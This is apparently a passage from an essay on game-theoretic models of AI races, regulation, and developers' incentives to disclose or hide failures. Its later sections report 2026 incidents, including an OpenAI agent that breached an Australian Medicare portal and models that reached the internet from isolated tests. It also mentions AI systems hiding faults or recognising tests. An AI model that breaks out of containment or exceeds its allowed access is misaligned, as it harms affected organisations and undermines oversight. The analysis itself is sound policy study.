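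A failure can also change what a player believes about its rival. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned and the rival's only 40%. The losses no longer cancel out, because letting the rival go first adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. With S = 0, the racing threshold becomes

(I − D × (own p − rival p)) / own p.

This is 10 at D = 50 and 0 at D = 100. At D = 100, the player would deploy an AGI with no commercial value just to stop the rival from deploying first. Such a player races faster the more it fears catastrophe. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by AI leaders, including Elon Musk's presentation of xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors.

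A developer that believes it is safer than its rival may be right, and if someone is going to deploy anyway, the world is better off with the safer developer in front. But both developers can believe they are the safer one, and then at least one of them must be wrong. Both then have a reason to deploy early, which leaves them less time for safety research.

An accident at one company could therefore slow that company and speed up its competitors. If a rival's accident lowers a player's estimate of the rival's *p* from 50% to 40% but doesn't change its estimate of its own *p*, the player's racing threshold at D = 50 falls from 20 to 10. An accident that people blame on methods all companies share would lower both estimates and slow both players a little. The effect depends largely on whether competitors attribute a failure to AI in general or to the company where it happened. Models from both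 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out break-ins in 2026, so neither company could easily treat such failures as the other's problem.

### The assumptions behind the result

The cancellation depends most on what happens if a player waits. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys for certain. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that nobody gains or loses anything if neither player deploys. If both players are equally safe and S = 0, the racing threshold becomes

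(I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D) / p.

At q = 1, this is the original result. At q = 0.9, the threshold is 30 when D = 100 and 120 when D = 1,000. A 10% chance that the rival will also hold back is therefore enough to make the size of the catastrophe matter again. That chance has a larger effect when *D* is larger, so the claim that *D* changes nothing is least reliable when *D* is very large.

The same reasoning limits the saviour premium. A larger *D* slows a player if deploying carries a greater risk of catastrophe than waiting, and speeds it up if waiting is riskier. Suppose a player gives its own AGI a 50% chance of alignment and the rival's 40%. Deploying then carries a 50% risk, and waiting carries a 60% risk multiplied by *q*, the probability that the rival will deploy. Fear of catastrophe makes this player race faster only if *q* is above about 83%.

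Tan defends his model as describing a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's progress as given. He contrasts it with a RAND Corporation model in which the players can still choose whether to race, and a severe enough catastrophe can make restraint stable. The distinction is reasonable, but it means Tan's result depends on each side believing that its rival will keep advancing, and evidence or agreements can change that belief.

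The thresholds also leave out what people could learn during a delay, because they compare leading and following at a single moment. In Tan's formula for safety research, the chance of misalignment shrinks by the same proportion in each period. If research so far has brought *p* to 50%, the same amount of time again would bring it to 75%. Suppose the rival needs that long to catch up. With V = 60 and D = 100, a player who deploys now has an expected payoff of −30, while one who waits and lets the rival deploy later has an expected payoff of −25. Waiting is now better even though the rival wins, and this gain from waiting is the value of a lead.

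The model also assumes that the loser gets nothing and that both players suffer the same loss. If the follower received 40% of the value, the racing threshold would rise from 20 to 100, and at 50% no value would make leading worthwhile. If the leader alone had to pay an extra 20 for deploying a misaligned system, the threshold would double to 40. Tan proposes both changes, through agreements to share the profits of AGI and through deposits that developers forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. Developers would have to pay the deposit in advance, because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. To make the leader wait until deployment benefits both players on balance, the penalty would have to be twice *D*. Tan admits that no company or government could pay that if *D* is global ruin, but smaller penalties still help.

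*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons companies go faster when they compete: arriving first wins more of the prize, and each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In the paper's example, three competing companies pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose one pace together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

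The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest for the prize depends on which of the two causes he removes first. Averaged over both orders, the share is 65%. It falls to 44% when racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore explains a speed he assumed and cannot show whether greater danger would reduce it.

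Its result about unilateral restraint is more useful here. When one company slows to the jointly chosen pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound everyone. This supports Anthropic's stated worry about pausing alone and suggests a weakness in the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed.

### Danger and impatience

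A warning might weaken the motive for prevention even without a race. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) start from the familiar idea that people care less about a future they may not live to see. They distinguish a person's annual risk of death, *m*, from the annual risk of human extinction, *M*. A selfish person multiplies the value of each further year by the factor (1 − m)(1 − M), so the two risks have the same effect. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves need not discount the future for their own death, because the next generation will be there to enjoy it, but extinction would kill that generation too. If births exactly replace deaths, this person's factor is 1 − M.

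A benefit that arrives in 50 years keeps about 61% of its value if people believe the risk of extinction is 1% a year, but only 8% if they believe it is 5%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who believe the risk is higher become more impatient, so they are less willing to pay for long-term projects, including those that would prevent extinction.

They allow an exception for people who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. These people can support the measure and at the same time lower their estimate of the risk, which makes them more patient again. The exception is broad, because people rarely support preventive measures they expect to fail.

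The argument also depends on the timing of the danger. The model assumes the same risk every year, so anyone who survives this year faces it again the next. If the danger is instead confined to a short period, removing a 50% risk is worth five times as much as removing a 10% risk. Many people who worry about AI think of the danger this way. The benefits of restraint may also arrive soon. At an extinction risk of 5% a year, a benefit two years away keeps 90% of its value.

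Most people are already very impatient. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, a few percentage points of extinction risk would change their behaviour little.

The paradox therefore only weakly explains why companies race, but it may help explain resignation. Someone who hears that the danger is growing and knows of no measure that would reduce it has less reason to make sacrifices for the future. Growiec and Prettner suggest that only confidence in a specific measure, such as a pause or a line of safety research, could counteract this. That is another reason to work out a response before a warning shot occurs.

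### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and had each run a company in a technological race. In every round, each participant chose either Safe, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The participant whose company had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and if the companies tied, the participants split the prize.

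A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two participants who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

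Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. But people in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in the main analysis, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. A separate measure of each person's appetite for risk also didn't predict their choices.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model's predictions. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in the regressions that controlled for participants' backgrounds. The groups also differed in nationality, although nationality did not significantly predict behaviour. In the main analysis, 67 of the 97 people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 24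 of the 105 in the 60% group. At most, the experiment suggests that people notice the difference between a small risk and a large one but not between a large risk and a very large one.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other influences, in analyses they had not planned in advance. The clearest was the rival's previous move. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, though this pattern was weaker.

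The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both participants had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a participant had chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Theory does not settle the matter either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model races between states and find that a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

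The experiment had no group that worked without a rival, so it cannot show that competition caused the risky choices. People who paid little attention to the payoffs would also tend to produce rates close to half, and the researchers' model fitted the data best when payoffs had little influence on behaviour.

The experiment's largest limitation is that the risk was private. Only a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback, and one player's recklessness could never cause a setback for the other. A misaligned AGI would harm both the winner and the loser, so the experiment does not test whether a shared loss cancels out. In Tan's model, a private loss should deter people, but raising it from 60% to 90% had no visible effect in the experiment. If this result holds outside the laboratory, penalties may deter people less than models predict.

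Participants who had just seen their rival choose Safe were also more likely to choose Safe next, whatever the risk. One company's visible restraint might therefore encourage restraint in another, although participants in this game could see exactly what their rival had done.

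## When greater danger does slow a race

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with these remarks and models a race between two companies, each of which may want to stop if the other does. In the basic version of the model, greater danger slows the race.

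### A race that can stop itself

Two companies develop the same technology. Each company's technology level rises by one unit per period until the company stops, and a company that has stopped cannot start again. Its profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. While either company is still advancing, each period carries a risk, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The hazard depends only on the level of the more advanced company. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears and both keep earning from what they have built.

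A company deciding whether to go a little further compares the hazard with the percentage by which its profit would rise if its rival stayed at the same level. If one more level would raise all its future profits by 20% but carries a 10% risk of losing them, the company goes on. It stops once the percentage gain has fallen to equal the hazard. The company's patience doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the loss are both shares of the same future profits.

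To illustrate, let a company's profit be

(1 + own level) / (1 + rival's level),

and let the hazard be the same at every level. (Fudenberg and Koh use other formulas. This one keeps the arithmetic short.) The proportional gain from advancing is then 1 / (1 + own level), so the race stops at level 9 if the hazard is 0.1 and at level 4 if it is 0.2.

Suppose both companies have reached level 9 at a hazard of 0.1. If one stops, the other sees this and has no reason to continue, because each further level would raise its profit by less than 10%. The first company therefore knows it can stop without falling behind. At level 5, stopping would be a mistake, because the other company could still raise its profit by 17% per level and would carry on to level 9.

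Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology never passes this ceiling in equilibrium if each company immediately sees when the other stops and both know that both are rational. They also find a floor, the level at which a company would stop if its rival had never started. With the formula above, the floor and the ceiling coincide.

The race becomes shorter as the danger grows, but it becomes only a little safer.

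| Hazard per period | Level at which the race stops | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0% |

If the companies went to level 9 regardless of the hazard, doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the probability of disaster from 59% to 83%. Because they react to the hazard, the probability instead falls to 55%. Their caution slightly more than offsets the extra danger, but it does not make a dangerous technology much safer than a mild one until the hazard is very high.

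In this illustration, two companies at equal levels earn a profit of 1 wherever they stop. Racing therefore adds risk without adding profit, and they would do best to agree never to start. Fiercer competition raises the level a race can reach. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two companies compete for shares of a prize. The race stops at about level 1 if they split the prize evenly whatever their levels, but it can go as far as level 3.5 if a lead of one level wins a company 73% of the prize.

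### When news of a stop travels slowly

A company can safely stop first only if its rival finds out that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a random delay before the rival finds out. During the delay, the company that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to a disaster that the rival may cause.

In the worked example, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% per period, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25%. The hazard is 1, so a race leads to disaster after one period on average. The discount rate is 10%. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, racing forever 1.18 times, and stopping alone while the rival never stops 0.74 times.

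If a company takes longer than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped, both companies may race forever, since neither gains by stopping while the other races. They could still stop together, but nothing guarantees it. With a shorter delay, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. Disaster takes only one period on average, so at a delay of 15 periods the rival has about a 6% chance of learning of the stop in time. A company is willing to stop despite those odds because racing is worth so little. At a hazard of 2, the limit rises to 35 periods, so a more dangerous technology requires less transparency to end the race.

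Even when news of a stop travels fast enough, each company would rather stop second and keep a small lead, so both may continue past the ceiling. But holding out gains a company only the lead it can build before its rival's stop becomes known, so the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

In 2026, outsiders depended on the companies for news about pauses. OpenAI took about three weeks to disclose that its second pause had ended, and during that time a competitor relying on public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect.

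### How much trust a stop requires

A company may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by supposing that each company might be a "crazy" type that races whatever happens. A real rival could behave this way without being irrational, for example if it thought the danger was negligible. A company's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being the rational type, and the outcome depends on which of three zones that probability falls in.

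- With low trust, neither company ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, two outcomes are possible. Rational companies may stop together at once, or both may race for ever.
- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out. This limits the chance that two rational companies race for ever. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the odds at which this zone begins, that chance is at most 25%.

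More transparency can at first make things worse when companies have agreed to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for confirmation is dangerous, because the company that waits prolongs the hazard. Faster news makes waiting less risky, so each company waits for the other and the agreement collapses.

Transparency has the opposite effect on a company that stops first. That company is betting that its rival is rational and will hear the news in time, and faster news makes it more likely to win the bet. The table shows the same worked example when each company thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational.

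| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | Rational companies may stop together, or race for ever |
| Between 0.6 and 2.3 periods | Both race for ever |
| Less than 0.6 periods | One company can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

A government that only partly improved monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that worse monitoring had allowed. But in this example, the problem arises only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, as monitoring improves, stopping first becomes worthwhile before checking becomes easy enough to spoil an agreement.

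Greater danger also reduces how much a company must trust its rival before stopping first. With instant news and the other numbers unchanged, a company facing a hazard of 0.6 will stop first only if it thinks there is at least a 13% chance that its rival is rational. That threshold falls to about 5% at a hazard of 1 and about 1% at a hazard of 2. These thresholds are low because racing is worth so little compared with stopping together, and they don't show how much trust real companies need.

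Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every company publishes its capability research at once. No company could then get ahead, and in his model they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. He notes that real publication falls short of this, because companies publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they do publish.

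### A shared loss that changes the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, reaches a similar conclusion about governments with a simpler model. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one at which they neglect safety. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the second receives a smaller amount *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the danger this creates.

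A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

For instance, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so that the gain is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

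| Shared cost (c) | Rival's choice | Payoff from baseline | Payoff from accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 66 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 46 |
| 30 | Accelerated | 14 | 30 |

When the rival accelerates, accelerating in return is better by 16 whether the shared cost is 10 or 30, because that cost cancels out, as it does in Tan's model of the AGI race. When the rival holds back, raising the cost from 10 to 30 makes holding back the better choice. A larger danger therefore makes mutual restraint stable, but not certain, because mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need ways to share information about the risks and verify each other's pace.

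In a second version of the game, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. At a shared cost of 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives. If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, a country that has committed to one pace will hold back as long as this earns it at least 0.67 more per round in ordinary returns than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 6.

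Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race between states. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. States that put survival first should then prefer to cooperate, but they face a "trust dilemma". A state may also have options besides speeding up and slowing down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage, and finds that in a single round the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

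### Why the models disagree

Tan's players race regardless of how bad the catastrophe would be, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies eventually stop. This is partly because Tan's result concerns the size of the loss, while Fudenberg and Koh vary its probability. But that is not the main reason, because size also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a disaster also cost each company an amount equal to the value of all its future profits, the company's loss would double, and at a hazard of 0.1 two tied companies would be ready to stop at level 4 instead of level 9.

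The main difference is what happens after one side holds back.

| Model | What the rival does if one side holds back | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Deploys anyway | A larger shared loss has no effect |
| Abraham and colleagues, if the rival accelerates | Accelerates anyway | None |
| Abraham and colleagues, if the rival holds back | Holds back | Restraint becomes stable once the cost is large enough |
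| Fudenberg and Koh | Stops when it sees the stop, if the gain has fallen to the hazard | The race stops earlier |
| Fudenberg and Koh, if the danger outlasts the race | Stops too, but the danger remains | A uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race |

The models also differ in what a company keeps when it stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that stops still earns from the technology it has built, so it has something to protect. In Tan's winner-takes-all case, the side that waits gets nothing even if all goes well.

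The last row of the table reverses the result. Suppose that building the technology leaves a permanent risk of collapse, whether or not anyone builds more. Stopping then avoids only the further growth of the hazard, and a company stops when its proportional gain has fallen to

growth of the hazard / (discount rate + hazard).

If the hazard grows by 0.01 per level and the discount rate is 0.05, a company facing a hazard of 0.05 stops when its gain has fallen to 10%. With the same growth rate but a hazard of 0.15, it continues until the gain has fallen to 5%. Fudenberg and Koh attribute this to having "nothing left to lose", since a company that expects a disaster soon has little future profit to protect. If the hazard is high but does not grow, the race never stops.

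Whether greater danger slows AI companies therefore depends on where the danger comes from. Stopping removes the danger that comes from training ever stronger models, but not the danger from models already in use or from stolen copies. Gan's scenario assumes equal amounts of each, but nobody has measured the split.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies know the hazard and cannot resume once they stop. Neither assumption held in 2026, when companies disagreed about the danger and OpenAI paused and resumed twice. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their ceiling no longer applies if companies can resume. The threat to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling or enforce an earlier stop.

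### A regulator who learns

A regulator can set a pace for every company under its authority, so none of them has to stop first. But the regulator has to choose that pace before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful.

In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back, and the more capable it has become, the more harm it does.

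The longer people go without a disaster, the less they should expect one. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a rate of 0.2 per year. After five years without one, they should lower their estimate from 50% to 27%, and after ten years to 12%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where the harm would be smallest. Adoption typically speeds up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

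Such a regulator should react strongly to danger. Suppose the discount rate is 5%, the old technology grows by 1% a year and the new one by 3%, and the new one already produces 25% more. Suppose also that the new technology has a 10% chance of being disastrous, that the disaster's arrival rate is 0.1 per year, and that a sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The regulator should then allow the new technology only in sectors where the harm would exceed its output by less than 40%. If the chance that it is disastrous rises to 20%, the regulator should not allow it in any sector.

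Faster progress can also justify slower adoption. If the new technology grows by 4% a year instead of 3%, the limit falls from 40% to 20%. This is because the damage after a disaster would grow faster, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This comparison holds the technology's current advantage fixed. Over time, faster growth also increases that advantage, which favours adoption. But Acemoglu and Lensman show that the reasons for caution outweigh this effect after some date, provided the potential damage is large.

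Unregulated companies adopt a new technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If that is impractical, a regulator can ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough. But Gans (2024) cites evidence that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law, which suggests that uncertainty about future rules can discourage useful work.

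In this model, quiet years are reassuring partly because trouble is assumed to become visible at a steady rate, however many sectors use the technology. If people would notice a coming disaster at only half the assumed rate, because AI systems hide their faults or companies hide incidents, five quiet years should lower a 50% belief to 38% instead of 27%, and a regulator who still assumed the full rate would relax too soon.

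### Learning by waiting and learning by building

Acemoglu and Lensman's regulator learns by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes this from learning by scaling a technology up. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up may commit society to something dangerous, because in the paper's model society can't scale the technology back down.

People can learn about a danger during a pause when the evidence depends on time or study. A side effect may take years to appear, and investigators may need months to understand an incident. OpenAI's break-out tests during its second pause, for example, did not need a more capable model. But some dangers may appear only in stronger systems. Studying a model that cannot recognise a test will not reveal how a later model behaves when it can recognise one. If people can learn about a danger only by building a stronger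 system, a long pause adds no knowledge. Building in small steps still makes sense, because people can stop after each one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may have scaled its technology by each date. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it were scaling the technology itself, given what it knows. Good news can raise later caps, while bad news can keep them where they are but cannot bring the technology back down.

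The regulator charges a company nothing below the cap and lets it go as slowly as it likes. In the model, the company is at least as well informed as the regulator and at least as willing to take risks, since it may capture more of the gains or ignore harm to others. If even such a company chooses to go slower than the cap, society does no worse than if the regulator had set the pace.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. If the technology has a finite number of levels, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace halfway through. That is a considerable advantage in AI policy, where Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when the drawbacks of keeping it began to look too great.

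Waiting also gives safety researchers time to find a remedy and governments time to pass laws, either of which may make a harmful technology safe. If remedies are harder to find at larger scales, the regulator has another reason to keep the cap low.

The theorem has two limitations that matter for AI. It covers a single company, not several in different countries, and a regulator that capped speed nationally would still worry about foreign rivals. The cap also depends on what the regulator knows, so it does not tighten when a company discovers a danger and keeps it secret.

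### How a weak rule can lower safety

Regulators may also respond to a danger with a rule that makes it worse. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer makes the system safe to some degree, and the specialist can then make it safer. Each pays for its own safety work, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

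If a regulator sets a minimum for the specialist only, the developer can cut its own safety work and leave the specialist to reach the minimum. A simple case shows how this lowers the final level. Let each of them receive revenue equal to the final safety level and pay the square of the safety it contributes. (In the paper, the two bargain over how to share the revenue. Here the split is fixed.)

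| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 for the specialist | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a required minimum, the product reaches a safety level of 1.0. A minimum of 0.9 lowers safety to 0.9, because the developer then contributes nothing and the specialist does just enough to comply. In this example, a minimum below 0.75 changes nothing, one between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety, and one somewhat above 1.0 raises it.

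Laufer and colleagues find that this can happen in a wide range of cases, but only if, without the rule, the developer was doing some safety work that it could cut and the specialist was making a profit that could pay for replacing that work. They also find that suitable minimums for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer than they would be without regulation. In the last row of the table, each company does more because the rule guarantees that the other will too.

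The model reduces safety to a single quantity that either company can supply. This fits a hospital chatbot that gives careless advice, because the specialist can add checks and filters. It fits misalignment less well, because a specialist may not be able to correct the goals of an AI system that someone else trained. In that case, a weak rule for specialists would discourage the developer's safety work, and no one else would have the means to replace it.

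## Why harder problems can make developers more secretive

Regulators and rivals can respond to a failure only if they hear about it, and the developer's own staff, who are often the first to know, have to decide whether to tell anyone. When alignment is harder, staff have more failures to report but may also have stronger reasons to keep quiet.

### When reporting a failure pays

Suppose a developer's AI system has failed and nobody outside the company knows. Reporting the failure costs the developer *R*, which includes lost customers, delayed products and closer regulation. If the developer hides the failure, outsiders discover it with probability *q*. The developer then pays *R* anyway, plus a further cost *L* for having hidden it. A developer that considers only its own costs reports the failure if

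q × (R + L) > R, which is the same as R < L × q / (1 − q).

The developer reports a problem if it would lose less by reporting than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the probability of discovery. The table gives three invented cases with L = 30.

| Case | Cost of reporting (R) | Chance of discovery (q) | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, one minor failure | 5 | 20% | 7 | Report |
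| Hard problem, one grave failure | 20 | 20% | 10 | Hide |
| Hard problem, five failures | 20 for all five | 67% | 34 | Report |

In the second case, the failure is more serious, so admitting it does the developer four times as much harm, but outsiders are no more likely to notice it. The harder problem therefore makes the developer more secretive. In the third case, each of the five failures has its own 20% chance of discovery, and anyone who finds one will look for the rest. The chance that all five stay hidden is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the developer does better to report them. Reporting becomes the better choice once there are three failures.

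A harder problem therefore leads to secrecy if it raises what a developer loses by reporting failures by a larger proportion than it raises the expected penalty for hiding them (the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty). The chance of discovery depends heavily on where the failures happen. Outsiders have nothing to find if a model misbehaves on the developer's own test servers, but a model that breaks into another organisation's computers may leave traces there.

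Employees can also reveal a failure. Suppose ten of them know about the grave failure in the second case, and each has a 3% chance of telling someone outside. The chance of discovery then rises from 20% to 41%, just above the 40% at which the developer would rather report the failure than hide it. Serious failures usually involve more staff, which makes them harder to hide.

A developer can decide to hide a failure only after someone at the company has recognised it. But a developer that trains away a symptom without fixing its cause may mislead outsiders just as badly, without intending to hide anything.

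### What secrecy does to everyone else

Hidden failures make alignment look easier than it is. An observer who doesn't know that developers are hiding them will be too reassured by a year with few reported failures, like the regulator in Acemoglu and Lensman's model who relaxes too soon.

When a developer keeps a failure secret, its rivals can't learn from it. In the spring of 2026, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reached the internet from tests that their developers had meant to isolate. Neither company told the public until July. If either had announced the problem earlier, the other might have checked its own tests.

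Regulators start late, and the people whose systems an AI agent has entered cannot repair them. That happened to the Australian government in 2026.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on November 23, to reconstruct what happened next.

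| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
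| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing old test and training runs and found the breach. It hadn't noticed the breach for most of the delay before its email, and only the last 29 days or so involved a decision about disclosure. During those weeks, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government system that the government could have fixed. Its email went to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

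Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that it was better to share even partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

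If discovery was that unlikely, a company considering only this breach would have had little reason to report it. But OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. If each organisation had only a 1% chance of noticing on its own, the chance that at least one would notice was about 63%. The company's conduct is consistent with the third case in the table, but also with a sincere wish to be honest after a slow start.

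OpenAI said publicly that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to check its records for further incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025, and that OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. A company that wanted to know as little as possible could have avoided both the expense and the obligation to tell anyone by not searching.

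The Australian government also wanted to control when the breach was announced, and the tabled messages show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. By December, the government had set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach had strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Google and Anthropic

In September, after press coverage, Google confirmed that it had had an incident in May. A company in that position is harmed by the disclosure itself, and people may also suspect that it would otherwise have said nothing. Whether Google deserves that suspicion depends on when its staff recognised what had happened.

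Anthropic announced its failures itself. The break-ins it disclosed on July 30 affected three organisations and dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Its head of safeguards testified at the Australian inquiry that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

Anthropic's record shows that serious failures do not always make a developer secretive. But its first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, which probably made disclosure easier. Journalists and security teams were already looking for similar incidents, so discovery was more likely. Anthropic also no longer risked being the only company with such a failure, which made reporting less risky. One company's openness can make the next company's more likely, though Google's later confirmation suggests that this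 effect is limited.

### Reasons to keep some things secret

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details. If a developer publishes how an agent broke into a portal, attackers can use the same method until someone repairs the flaw. A report that explains how a user got past a model's safeguards can help others misuse the model. These are reasons to delay publication, but they do not justify withholding the details from the portal's owner, who has to repair the flaw.

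A developer might also keep quiet to avoid speeding up its rivals. Information about capabilities can calm a race or intensify it, depending on how close the competitors find they are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the balance between these effects depends on decisiveness, written *m*, which measures how reliably a small lead wins the race. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level, but luck also matters. The first state wins with probability

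1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂))).

A lead of 0.1 gives the first state a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. When *m* is low, luck matters more than a small lead, so states gain little by cutting safety. When *m* is high, two states that know they are level can each gain a lot by taking slightly more risk than the other.

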